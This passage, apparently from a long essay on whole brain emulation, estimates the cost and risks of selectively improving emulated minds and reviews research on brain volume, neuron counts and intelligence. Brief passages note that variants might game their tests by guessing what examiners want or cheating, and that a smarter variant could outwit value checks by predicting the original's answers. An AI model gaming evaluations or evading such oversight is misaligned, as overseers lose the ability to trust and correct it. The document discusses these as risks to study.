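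A brain that tolerates damage is not necessarily easy to improve. People can survive losing a hemisphere, so a very large change need not be fatal, but a search for improvements needs changes that help. A system may tolerate damage because most changes to it make little difference either way. Robustness does help indirectly, because variants survive long enough for someone to test them, and harmless changes can accumulate until some combination proves useful.

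There are better reasons to think that improvements exist. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and they had to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal. An emulation has none of these constraints, so settings that were sensible compromises in a living brain might not be the best for it. People also differ widely in intelligence, so brains quite similar to an average person's can work much better. But those differences arise over years of development, and nobody knows which settings in an adult brain would reproduce them. The operator could get much of this benefit simply by scanning an exceptional person. The search would then start from a brain that already works unusually well, and random changes to it would be more likely to do harm.

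Chalmers sees little initial plausibility in the idea that human brains are at a local maximum, from which no easy path leads to greater intelligence. Experiments on emulated animals could test this idea before anyone altered a human mind. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse. If costs scale with the number of neurons, an emulated mouse would need about 16 H100-equivalents, and testing a generation of 100 mice for 90 subjective days would cost around $1.4 million. If 20 generations of selection did not produce a mouse that learned new mazes faster, a search on human emulations would look like a poor investment. Success in mice would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same changes improve abstract reasoning.

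### What the search would cost

The essay assumes that hardware would let emulations run much faster than people. The informal estimate puts the limit at about five times real time and the price at $40,000 per clock hour, which makes the search slow and expensive but not absurdly so. Testing a variant for 90 subjective days takes 18 clock days and costs $17 million. A generation of 100 variants, run at once, costs about $1.7 billion, and 20 generations take about a year and cost $35 billion.

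| Search | Time per generation | Cost per generation | Total for 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 variants, 90 subjective days, 5 times real time | 18 days | $1.7 billion | 1 year, $35 billion |
| Same, at twice real time | 45 days | $4.3 billion | 2.5 years, $86 billion |
| Same as the first, with emulations ten times cheaper | 18 days | $173 million | 1 year, $3.5 billion |
| Same as the first, with tests of 9 subjective days | 1.8 days | $173 million | 36 days, $3.5 billion |
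| All 100 tested for 1 subjective day, then the best 10 for 90 days | 18 days | $192 million | 1 year, $3.8 billion |

Running 100 variants at once would take two million H100-equivalents, 5 percent of the roughly 40 million that the commentator expects to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. Renting so many would probably raise the price. Emulations that needed less computing power would ease this problem but wouldn't make the search faster. Shorter tests would save time and money. If ten subjective hours of puzzles were enough to identify the best variant, a generation would cost $8 million, and all 20 generations would take less than two days.

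A few hours of puzzles, however, would measure only how well each variant uses what it already knows. It would take months to see whether a variant learned a difficult subject faster, or remained sane. Screening the variants briefly and then testing the best ten at length is an attractive compromise, but it would discard any variant that would have started badly and later overtaken the rest.

Twenty generations is an arbitrary number, and the search might stall after finding a few easy improvements. Chalmers raises a similar possibility about machines that design their successors. A 10 percent improvement might lead to only a 5 percent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Gains that shrink at this rate level off about 21 percent above the starting point.

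### Tests that reward the wrong thing

Selection improves whatever the test measures. If the examiners reward speed, they may get impulsive minds that do well on short problems and give up on long ones. If they reuse questions every generation, they will favour changes that happen to suit those questions. They can avoid practice effects by restarting each variant from a state before it had seen the exam, but they would still need new problems from many fields to tell whether a gain was general. Some variants might also score well by guessing what the examiners want or by cheating.

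The tests would also have to check for sanity. Hanson warned in 1994 that emulations missing some important detail, such as the way hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. A deliberately altered emulation would run a similar risk, because a brain's regulatory mechanisms evolved to work within a narrow range. One participant in an online discussion credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with calling self-enhancement "a desperate race between how smart you are and how crazy you are". Some failures, such as seizures, would be obvious within seconds. Paranoia or a slow loss of interest in other people might emerge only after many subjective months, by which time the variant could already have several generations of descendants.

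### Damaged copies

The essay acknowledges that a search would probably create many psychologically broken copies. In the example above, 20 generations would produce 1,980 rejected variants and almost 500 years of subjective experience, much of it in impaired minds. If emulations can suffer, the search would be an experiment on people that no ethics committee would approve today.

Whether emulations can suffer depends partly on unresolved questions about consciousness. Mandelbaum notes that two of the leading theories define consciousness by what a state does in the mind, so a program could have it. A third, the biological theory, ties consciousness to the particular machinery of living brains. He considers it still a serious contender but does not claim it is true. He also doubts that a mind without any feelings could be motivated to do anything. If he is right, an emulation that tried hard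 on its tests would probably have feelings, and so would the variants that failed them.

An operator could reduce the harm by stopping a variant at the first sign of distress and pausing it instead of deleting it. Storing a variant would cost far less than running it. On the commentator's figures, an emulation's state occupies 3 to 5 petabytes, and cloud storage costs about $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping a paused variant for a month would cost around $80,000, as much as running it for two hours. Pausing would not undo any suffering that had already happened, and someone would still have to decide whether to restart the variant, repair it or keep it in storage indefinitely.

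The person scanned might consent to all this in advance, but it is unclear whether that consent could bind an altered copy that wanted to go on living. Using only volunteers would also affect whose minds entered the search. The essay's author expected the first people to undergo a destructive scan to be unusually tolerant of risk, and those who ran such experiments on themselves to be unusually untroubled by broken copies. He worried that both groups would tend to be careless about preserving their values.

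### Value drift

A search could change what an emulation wants as well as how well it thinks. This value drift is hard to avoid because the same chemicals affect both. Dopamine is involved in motivation as well as learning, and Mandelbaum cites evidence linking testosterone, cortisol and serotonin to aggression. A setting that made a variant concentrate for longer might do so by making it care less about its friends.

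How far values drifted would depend on whether selection kept pushing them in the same direction. If each generation changed them by the same small amount in a random direction, the changes would partly cancel out, and the total after 20 generations would be about 4.5 times a single change. If the tests favoured the same change every time, such as greater ruthlessness, the total would be 20 times a single change. An operator could also cause drift deliberately. In 1994 Hanson suggested that investors might shape emulations' values quickly by repeatedly trying crude modifications from identical starting points. He did not advocate this, but he thought someone would probably do it if it worked.

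Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much a slight drift would matter. One thought a search would most likely produce a mind that kept the human desire for power but lacked compassion. The author replied that the goals might all remain, with only their weights changed, in which case a capable mind could still satisfy most of them. This reply is reasonable for small changes in weight, but not if a variant loses a goal altogether. An operator who did not understand how the brain represents goals could not easily tell which had happened.

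Emulation does provide a good standard of comparison, the unaltered original. The operator could restore it at any time, give it and a variant the same moral choices, and look for differences. The original could also question the variant, perhaps better than a stranger could. But these tests would become less reliable as the variants became more intelligent, since a sufficiently intelligent one could work out what the original would say.

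### Slowing the search, or stopping it

The essay proposes two ways to limit value drift. One is to wait a long time between generations, so that each improved mind can study the search and redesign it to better preserve that mind's values. The other is to stop once the emulations are somewhat more intelligent than people, while their values are still close to the original's. The emulations could then work on other problems, including how to build an artificial intelligence that shares human values.

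A subjective year of reflection after each of 20 generations would add only about $1.4 billion to the $35 billion search, because only the winner of each generation needs to keep running. But it would add four years of clock time, so the search would take five years instead of one. A rival who skipped the reflection would finish far ahead. Stopping the search early would also let a rival who carried on get ahead.

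Both remedies therefore require the same restraint from everyone who can run a search, so the essay's author thought it safer for emulation technology to be heavily regulated or controlled by a single organisation. He acknowledged that people who worry more about bad actors than about accidents might reasonably disagree, because a monopoly would be dangerous if the organisation that held it had bad intentions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that artificial intelligence built by other means would probably arrive first and be easier to improve, so its developers would have to show restraint too, which looks unlikely without a global moratorium.

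According to the essay, slow tests have one advantage. If judging a mind requires giving it months of difficult work, the search cannot move quickly in subjective time, and unaltered emulations running at the same speed could monitor it. A quick and reliable test of intelligence would greatly reduce the resources the search needs but would remove much of this protection.

A blind search tries changes without any guide to which are likely to help, so it produces many failed variants. An engineer with even a rough idea of which direction to go in could test far fewer. Brain size is attractive because it offers one possible direction. Someone can specify an emulation with 10 percent more cortical neurons without knowing how any circuit works, although connecting those neurons usefully would be harder. People also differ in brain size already, so researchers can check whether those with larger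 brains tend to be more intelligent.

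## Brain volume and intelligence among humans

People with larger brains tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the difference is small. Among healthy people the correlation between brain volume and IQ is about 0.25, and it might be 0.3 or slightly more if the tests were perfect. Given two random people of the same sex, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time.

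The correlation is useful to someone who wants to enlarge an emulation only if larger brains make people more intelligent. A healthy childhood or genes with several effects might instead produce both a larger brain and a higher score.

### How strong the correlation is

Nineteenth-century researchers could only measure the outside of the head, but modern researchers can measure the brain itself using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Software divides each scan into small cubes, often a millimetre across, sorts them into grey matter, white matter and fluid, and adds up the volume of each. Grey matter contains the neurons' cell bodies and most of their dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and synapses. White matter consists mainly of the insulated fibres that connect distant regions.

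In 1991 Lee Willerman and colleagues published the first comparison of MRI scans with IQ in healthy people. They found a correlation between brain volume and IQ of 0.51 among 20 male students and 0.33 among 20 female students. With only 20 people, a result of 0.51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and later studies mostly found weaker correlations.

Researchers combine such studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their results and usually gives more weight to larger samples. In 2005, Michael McDaniel pooled data on 1,530 healthy people and found a correlation of 0.33 between brain volume and intelligence. Ten years later, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues added patients and many unpublished results, which raised the total to about 8,000 people and lowered the correlation to 0.24.

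The largest meta-analysis so far, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), covers more than 26,000 people in 194 samples. In the 123 samples of healthy people, the average correlation was again 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for samples in which scores varied less than in the population. The researchers then repeated their analysis with 432 combinations of reasonable choices, such as whether to include children, patients or weaker tests. The summary correlations for full IQ tests ranged from 0.10 to 0.37.

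Two other studies used UK Biobank, a health project that scans tens of thousands of British adults on identical machines. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people. They registered their analysis in advance and adjusted for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry. Each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain volume went with a test score 0.14 SD higher, or about two IQ points. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 people aged 44 to 81. They used four tests to estimate general intelligence and found a correlation of 0.28.

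These results are not independent, because the UK Biobank studies share many participants and about a third of the healthy people in the 2022 meta-analysis come from the study by Cox and colleagues.

| Study | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| McDaniel, healthy people, partly corrected for restricted range | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Pietschnig's 2015 meta-analysis, healthy people and patients | about 8,000 | 0.24 |
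| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19, or 0.25 corrected for an unreliable test |
| Cox and colleagues | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | 23,403 | 0.24, or 0.29 corrected for restricted range |

### Why some estimates are twice as high as others

A short or narrow test weakens the observed correlation because luck and specific skills affect the score. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which researchers can estimate by giving the same people the test twice. Nave and colleagues used a two-minute test of 13 questions. When participants took it again, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.19 by the square root of 0.60 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.25.

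Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argued that poor tests had made the link between the two look weaker than it is. They rated each study's intelligence test by its length, number of subtests and the variety of abilities it covered. An "excellent" test took at least 40 minutes and had at least nine subtests covering three or more kinds of ability. Across studies of healthy adults, the correlation rose from a little over 0.2 with "fair" tests to 0.39 with excellent ones, and they concluded that the true correlation is about 0.40.

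Their figure for excellent tests came from only 13 samples with 565 people in total. By 2022 Pietschnig and colleagues had 51 such samples, averaging 0.31, compared with 0.19 for tests rated good. When they followed the specification that Gignac and Bates preferred, including the correction for restricted range, they got 0.34. Better tests seem to reveal a stronger correlation, although the seven samples with only fair tests averaged 0.33. The correlation for excellent tests is probably below 0.40.

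The correction for restricted range adjusts for samples whose scores vary less than those of the whole population, such as the university students recruited for many early studies. A sample that leaves out most people with low scores also leaves out much of the variation that brain size might help to explain. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the students' IQs have an SD of 12 instead of 15, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.24. The adjustment is legitimate, but it requires the SD of each sample's scores, which many studies did not report.

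Publication bias, by contrast, inflates estimates of the correlation. A researcher who finds a strong correlation is more likely to publish it than one who finds nothing, especially if brain size was not the main subject of the study. In the 2015 meta-analysis, published results averaged 0.30 and unpublished ones 0.17. The averages were closer in 2022, at 0.25 and 0.21. Pietschnig and colleagues also used two statistical methods that estimate how many weak results are missing from the literature, and these reduced the average to 0.20 or 0.21. The correlations in new studies have declined over the years, as one would expect if small early studies were published mainly when their results were striking.

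The UK Biobank studies avoid most of this bias because the researchers chose their analysis beforehand and could have published either result. After correcting for unreliable tests, the researchers estimate a correlation of 0.25 to 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in intelligence. Learning someone's brain volume would reduce the standard deviation of your uncertainty about their IQ from 15 points to 14.4.

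### Whether a larger brain causes higher intelligence

An effect of intelligence on brain size probably explains little of the correlation between them, even though learning can change the brain. The skull reaches nearly its full size in childhood, so adult learning can hardly enlarge the space inside it. Yet Pietschnig and colleagues found that this space correlates with IQ at least as strongly as brain volume does, at 0.28 compared with 0.24.

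A more plausible worry is that something else affects both brain volume and intelligence. Children from wealthier homes may eat better, suffer fewer infections and attend better schools. To check for this, Nave and colleagues adjusted for place of birth and neighbourhood deprivation instead of genetic ancestry, and the correlation was still 0.19. But a participant's neighbourhood in late middle age is weak evidence of what their childhood home was like 50 years earlier.

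Comparing siblings is a better test because full siblings have the same parents and ancestry and usually grow up in the same home. If a privileged home produced both larger brains and higher scores, it would do so for all the children in it, so we would not expect the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. Two early studies with about 35 pairs of siblings each found no significant correlation within families, which some took as evidence against a causal effect. But a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.18 less than one time in five.

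Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, had far more data. In a sample of 1,022 young American twins and siblings, the sibling with the larger brain did tend to score higher, with a correlation within families of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. They found almost the same correlation, 0.19, in 1,349 pairs of adolescent twins from Minnesota, using head circumference as a proxy for brain size. These correlations are about two-thirds as strong as those among unrelated people, which suggests that family background explains some, but not most, of the usual correlation.

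Siblings still differ in ways that could affect both brain volume and intelligence. One may have had a difficult birth or a serious illness. Unless they are identical twins, they also differ in their genes, and a gene that enlarges the brain may separately improve how its synapses work.

#### Evidence from genes

Genetic differences account for most of the variation in brain volume within the populations studied. *What Twin Studies Tell Us About the Heritability of Brain Development* cites an estimate of 90 percent from Dutch twins and their siblings. Geneticists can therefore ask whether the genetic variants that enlarge brains also raise test scores.

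To estimate the genetic correlation between two traits, researchers begin with a genome-wide association study of each, which tests millions of positions in the genome for variants that are slightly more common in people with, say, larger brains. Each variant has a tiny effect, so the studies need tens or hundreds of thousands of people. The genetic correlation measures how closely the variants' effects on one trait match their effects on the other. For brain size and intelligence it is about 0.3, according to the estimate that Nave and colleagues cite. This means that the two traits have some genetic causes in common, but that most of the genetic variation in intelligence has little to do with brain size. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes*, also identified genes that the two traits share.

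Researchers use Mendelian randomisation to test whether the genes shared by head size and intelligence reflect cause and effect. Inheritance serves as a natural experiment because chance decides which of a parent's two variants a child receives. Researchers choose variants associated with a larger head and check whether people who carry them also score higher on intelligence tests. If a variant adds 0.05 SD to head size and 0.01 SD to test scores, dividing the second number by the first suggests that each SD of head size adds 0.2 SD of intelligence. The researchers then average this ratio over many variants.

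*Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* reports such an analysis. Variants that give infants larger heads were associated with higher intelligence, while those for greater weight or length at birth were not. This is evidence against the idea that head size matters only as a sign of healthy growth in general. But the calculation assumes that the variants affect intelligence only by enlarging the head. A variant that makes cells divide more often before birth might also alter how they connect, and the estimated effect of head size would then include any benefit from the altered connections.

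Lee and colleagues addressed this problem by looking for an asymmetry. If larger brains cause higher intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should generally raise intelligence too, but many variants that raise intelligence should not affect brain size, because they act in other ways. If a third factor caused both, the pattern would be more even. The researchers used years of education in place of IQ, because far more people had provided that information, and found the asymmetry that a causal effect of brain size predicts. Their estimate was 0.72 on a scale from 0 (no causal effect) to 1 (fully causal). The scale measures how one-sided the genetic pattern is, so the estimate does not mean that 72 percent of the ordinary correlation is causal.

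Another weakness of genetic evidence from unrelated people is that parents' genes affect children through the home the parents provide as well as through inheritance. *Schooling substantially improves intelligence, but neither lessens nor widens the impacts* compared 792 siblings using a score that adds up many variants linked to cognitive ability, and found that the score's effect on one part of intelligence was only about half as large within families as between them. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, note that results of genome-wide studies do replicate within families, and conclude that they partly reflect real effects of DNA. This is good reason to believe that the variants affect intelligence, but it does not establish that they do so by enlarging the brain.

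Elliott (2018) examined this question using a genetic score for educational attainment in four studies totalling 7,965 people. People with higher scores had slightly larger brains and did better on cognitive tests, and there was some evidence that brain size partly explained the link between genetic scores and test performance. Brain size is therefore probably one of many causes of intelligence. If the sibling studies are a fair guide, an extra SD of brain volume adds at most about 2.7 IQ points (0.18 × 15).

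### Men, women and the simple view

The average difference in intelligence between men and women is close to zero, although Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that men's brains are larger by about 1.41 SD on average. If extra brain volume had the same effect on intelligence whatever its source, men would score higher. A correlation of 0.24 between volume and intelligence implies 3.6 IQ points per SD of volume, which would put men about five points above women. A correlation of 0.40 would put them more than eight points above.

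Some test makers have removed questions that favoured one sex, which weakens the comparison because equal averages then result partly from how the tests were designed. But Nave and colleagues found only small differences between men and women on all the cognitive tests they examined, although sex and brain volume correlated at 0.62.

Men also have larger bodies, and some of their extra brain tissue may serve the extra muscle and skin. Within each sex, though, body size explains little of the correlation between brain volume and intelligence. The correlation rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 when Nave and colleagues stopped adjusting for height.

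*Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure, function and connections probably compensate for the difference in size between men's and women's brains. Women have a thicker cortex, for example. If so, extra volume could still help if all else stays the same, and the correlation between volume and intelligence within each sex supports this. Most studies find a similar correlation for men and women. Cox and colleagues estimated 0.21 for men and 0.26 for women, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Sexual dimorphism in the relationship between brain complexity, volume and general intelligence* reports a larger difference. Its correlations were significant for women in every group, but not for men in two of the groups.

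The sex difference therefore refutes the simple view, though greater size may still have a benefit. It also suggests that brains of quite different sizes can be equally intelligent. This would matter a great deal to an engineer deciding whether to add tissue or arrange it better.

### What volume might stand for

An MRI scan cannot show individual cells. If larger brains do tend to work better, it could be because they have more neurons, more cortex, more connections or larger cells. An engineer enlarging an emulated brain would need to know which, because increasing the wrong one might achieve nothing.

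#### Neuron number

The usual assumption is that larger brains have more neurons and can therefore process information in more complex ways. *Beyond a bigger brain* gives this as a plausible explanation for the link between brain volume and intelligence. But volume is only a rough guide to neuron number, because volume also depends on how tightly the cells are packed and how much of the tissue is fibres, blood vessels and supporting cells.

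Researchers can count a brain's neurons only after death. In 1997 Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen published counts for the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cerebral cortex, in 94 Danes. The two researchers counted the cells in small samples taken at regular intervals and scaled up the results. The women averaged 19 billion neurons and the men 23 billion. Both averages are higher than the 16 billion given earlier for the cerebral cortex, which comes from a different method. The highest individual count was more than twice the lowest.

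People with no known brain disease can apparently differ twofold in their number of cortical neurons. Men and women differ by around four billion on average, with no corresponding difference in IQ. Neuron number is therefore unlikely to have a strong and simple effect on intelligence.

Nicharatch Songthawornpong, Pakkenberg and colleagues later compared neuron counts directly with intelligence in 50 Danish men, using tests the men had taken while alive. The number of neurons did not correlate significantly with the scores. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because if neuron number correlated with intelligence as strongly as brain volume does (0.24), a study of 50 people would miss the correlation more often than not. Nobody has yet counted neurons in enough people with known IQs to settle the question.

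#### Cortex and connections

The volume of the cortex is its area multiplied by its thickness. Area and thickness partly reflect different events in development. Early divisions of the cells that produce neurons mainly determine the area, while thickness depends more on the number, size and spacing of cells in each patch. Two brains with the same volume of cortex could therefore have quite different structures.

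When Nave and colleagues considered grey matter, white matter and fluid together, grey matter volume had the strongest association with test scores, at 0.13, compared with 0.06 for white matter and 0.05 for fluid. Cox and colleagues also found differences between regions. The volume of the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain and relays signals to and from the cortex, correlated with general intelligence at about 0.25, nearly as strongly as whole-brain volume did. The correlation reached about 0.2 for parts of the frontal lobes, but only 0.07 to 0.10 for parietal regions, towards the back of the head. Since larger brains tend to have larger versions of every region, we cannot tell from these figures what would happen if someone enlarged only one.

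There is little evidence on how the brain's connections relate to intelligence. Cox and colleagues measured how water diffuses along the white matter, which gives some indication of the condition of its fibres, and found correlations with intelligence below 0.1. No scanner can count synapses in a living person, so nobody knows whether people with larger brains have proportionally more synapses, or whether having more explains their scores.

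#### Health and ageing

A large brain may also be a sign that development went well. Malnutrition, infection and harmful mutations can leave a person with both a smaller brain and a lower score, without the smaller brain causing the lower score. The result for birth weight and length counts against this explanation in its broadest form, but problems specific to the brain could still account for part of the correlation.

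Brains also shrink with age, so a small brain at 75 may once have been large, which could mislead a study of older adults. Cox and colleagues compared participants above and below 63. In the older group, several measures of tissue volume and white matter damage together accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in intelligence, compared with 9.5 percent for total volume alone. In the younger group, these measures explained no more than total volume did. The condition of the tissue therefore seems to matter more in old age. But shrinkage cannot fully explain the correlation between brain volume and intelligence, because Pietschnig and colleagues found the same average correlation, 0.24, in children and adults.

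#### Larger and faster neurons

Surgeons sometimes have to remove a little healthy tissue from the temporal lobe to reach a tumour or the source of epileptic seizures, and the neurons in this tissue survive for a while in a dish. Natalia Goriounova and colleagues (2018) examined such neurons from fewer than 50 patients who had taken IQ tests before their operations. Patients with higher scores tended to have neurons with longer, more complex dendrites and faster electrical spikes during repeated firing. In computer models, neurons with larger dendrites could follow rapid changes in their input more precisely.

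The correlation between dendrite length and IQ was about 0.5, but the researchers measured dendrites in only 25 patients. The patients also had serious neurological conditions, and all the tissue came from one part of the brain. Willerman and colleagues found a similar correlation between brain volume and IQ in a similarly small sample, and it fell by half as the evidence grew.

In a later study from the same research programme, Djai Heyer and colleagues found that patients with higher verbal IQs had a thicker cortex in the left temporal lobe. The upper layers were thicker because the cells were larger and further apart, not because there were more of them. Cox and colleagues cite evidence from scans that people with sparser and better organised dendrites may score higher than their grey matter volume would predict.

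If these findings hold up, some of the benefit of a larger brain comes from larger neurons, and adding standard neurons to an emulation would not reproduce that part. Lengthening the dendrites of existing neurons or speeding up their spikes might work better, but this would require a neuron model detailed enough to include dendrites.

### Doubling the brain on paper

It is tempting to use the correlation to predict what a much larger brain could do. The expected gain in IQ points is

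gain = 15 × r × n,

where r is the correlation between volume and IQ, and n is the number of SDs by which volume increases. With r = 0.24, each SD of volume brings 3.6 points. If one SD is about 10 percent of the average brain, doubling the brain adds 10 SD, for a gain of 36 points.

This assumes that every extra cubic centimetre raises intelligence by the same amount. It might be more realistic to suppose that equal percentage increases bring equal gains, so that going from one litre to two helps as much as going from two to four. On this logarithmic scale, each SD multiplies the volume by 1.1, so doubling it takes ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 SD, and adds 26 IQ points.

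The figure of 10 percent is a little too high. The participants in Cox and colleagues' study had an average brain volume of 1,168 cubic centimetres with an SD of 111, or 9.5 percent of the average. But that SD includes the difference between men and women, whereas the correlations compare people of the same sex. With that difference removed, the SD is about 8 percent. A smaller SD increases the predicted gain from doubling brain volume, because the doubling amounts to more SDs. The table gives the predicted gain in IQ points from doubling an average brain, including for the correlation of 0.18 found within families.

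| Correlation | Linear, SD 10% | Logarithmic, SD 10% | Linear, SD 8% | Logarithmic, SD 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 24 |
| 0.24 | 36 | 26 | 45 | 32 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 44 | 75 | 54 |

One can also estimate the gain without using the SD of brain volume. In an analysis that counted only grey and white matter, Nave and colleagues found that each additional 100 cubic centimetres was associated with 0.17 SD of test score. At that rate, another 1,168 cubic centimetres would add about 30 points, or around 37 after correction for the test's unreliability. This result falls within the range of the linear estimates, but it relies on the same kind of data and the same assumption that the relationship stays linear.

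Even the higher figures are within the human range. A gain of 36 points would take an average person to an IQ of 136, which about one person in 120 already reaches, so an operator could get the same result by scanning one of those people instead. Enlargement would be more valuable if it worked equally well on someone already exceptional, but the correlation does not establish that it would. Nave and colleagues noticed that the relationship seemed to weaken or disappear among people with the largest and smallest brains.

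Studies of ordinary human variation cannot show what happens at double the normal volume. Cox and colleagues excluded anyone more than 4 SD from the average, so the largest brains in their sample were at most about 40 percent above it. A relationship that is close to linear between 900 and 1,500 cubic centimetres might level off soon above that range. The predictions also depend on the whole correlation being causal. Even the figure from siblings may partly reflect genes that improve the brain in ways unrelated to its size.

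The estimates could also be too low. A larger biological brain needs longer fibres, which delay its signals. An emulation's operator could shorten these delays in software, and the emulation would not face the body's limits on energy and head size. If these constraints cancel out part of the advantage of a larger brain in living people, extra neurons might raise intelligence more in an emulation than in a person. Nobody has measured how large this effect might be.

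A more basic difference between a person with a large brain and an enlarged emulation is when they get their extra neurons. The person's formed mostly before birth, then took part in some two decades of growth, pruning and learning, including the formation of the person's first concepts and the skills built on them. An adult emulation would receive its extra neurons after its existing circuits had settled into working without them. The human correlation compares brains that grew to different sizes, so it doesn't show whether a finished brain would make good use of added neurons. People with abnormally large brains and animals whose brains scientists have experimentally enlarged provide some evidence from outside the normal range of brain sizes.

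## Brain size across species and in experimentally enlarged brains

Mammal brains range from less than a tenth of a gram in the smallest shrews to almost eight kilograms in the sperm whale. Healthy human brains rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so comparing species covers a far wider range than comparing people. But species also differ in their bodies, senses and lifespans, and in how their brains are wired. Comparing them can show that animals with larger brains tend to be better at a task, but not that enlarging one animal's brain would improve its performance. A few experiments have tested this more directly by producing fish and mice with larger brains than usual.

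### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found that brains of equal mass can have quite different numbers of neurons. Researchers had long assumed the numbers were about the same, and so compared brains by mass. To count neurons, her group uses a method she developed with Roberto Lent. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which leaves loose cell nuclei, and stir the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They then count the nuclei in a few small samples under a microscope, use an antibody to find what fraction belongs to neurons, and scale up to the whole volume.

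In most groups of mammals, larger brains have bigger neurons that lie further apart. Primate neurons stay almost as densely packed as the brain grows. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, give formulas for the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, N, in a brain with a mass of M grams. In round numbers they are

primates: N = 27 million × M^0.933

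whales and hoofed animals such as cattle: N = 25 million × M^0.6.

Doubling the mass of a primate's brain therefore brings 91 percent more cortical neurons, while doubling a cow's brings only 52 percent more.

The human brain roughly fits the primate pattern. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the mass expected for its total number of neurons, and that its ratio of cerebellar to cortical neurons is similar to that of other mammals. For a brain of 1.4 kilograms, the primate formula predicts 24 billion cortical neurons, 50% more than the 16 billion that researchers have counted. Humans still have about twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which rank next among primates.

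This is the most encouraging evidence from other species for anyone who wants to enlarge an emulation. If evolution produced human intelligence by adding more of the tissue that apes already had, adding even more might raise intelligence further. However, neuron counts don't show how the neurons are arranged. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites Korbinian Brodmann's old estimate that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30 percent of the human neocortex but only 17 percent of a chimpanzee's. Counts also differed about twofold among the Danes in Pakkenberg and Gundersen's study, though their abilities presumably didn't differ as much as a human's and a gorilla's.

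### Elephants and whales

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the cerebral cortex | Neurons in the cerebellum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.4 kg | 16 billion | 69 billion |
| African elephant | about 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion | 251 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion | 54 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum. They suggest that the elephant needs so many there for specialised senses and movements. Its cortex is about twice as heavy as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The location of neurons therefore matters as well as their number. An engineer who tripled the number of neurons in an emulation by enlarging only the cerebellum would have little reason to expect better reasoning.

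Until recently, whales were the best argument against the importance of neuron number. Pakkenberg and a colleague estimated in 2007 that a minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, and a later estimate for the pilot whale exceeded 37 billion, more than twice the human number. Both estimates came from counting cells in thin slices of tissue. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues instead dissected half of one minke whale's brain, dissolved all of it and found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. The whale's cortex has about twice the mass of a human's and a fifth of the neurons, so its neurons are packed roughly a tenth as densely.

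The researchers think the older counts sampled too little tissue. The 2007 study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. Each slice probably had around 20 counting frames, so the average was less than one neuron per frame. Glial cells, the brain's supporting cells, were much more common, so the frames contained enough of them, and the two methods roughly agree on their number. This makes it unlikely that dissolving the tissue simply loses cells. The new result comes from a single whale, but individuals of a species typically vary by 20 to 50 percent, which could not explain a fourfold gap. Herculano-Houzel's group had also predicted low counts for whales before measuring one.

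Following the correction, *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2025) withdrew the same group's earlier argument that whales surpass humans in cortical neurons without surpassing them in cognition. Whales instead suggest that a heavy cortex with few neurons does not produce a humanlike mind, though this is partly an assumption, since nobody has tested a minke whale's reasoning. The distinction between mass and neuron number is convenient for an emulation, because a program has no volume to enlarge and its operator would have to add neurons or synapses anyway.

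### Which measure best predicts performance

Because some brain tissue serves the body, researchers often adjust brain size for body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass of a typical mammal with the same body mass. In Harry Jerison's classic version, the typical brain mass in grams is 0.12 × P^(2/3), where P is body mass in grams. For a 65-kilogram person, this gives 194 grams, so a 1.4-kilogram brain has an EQ of about 7.

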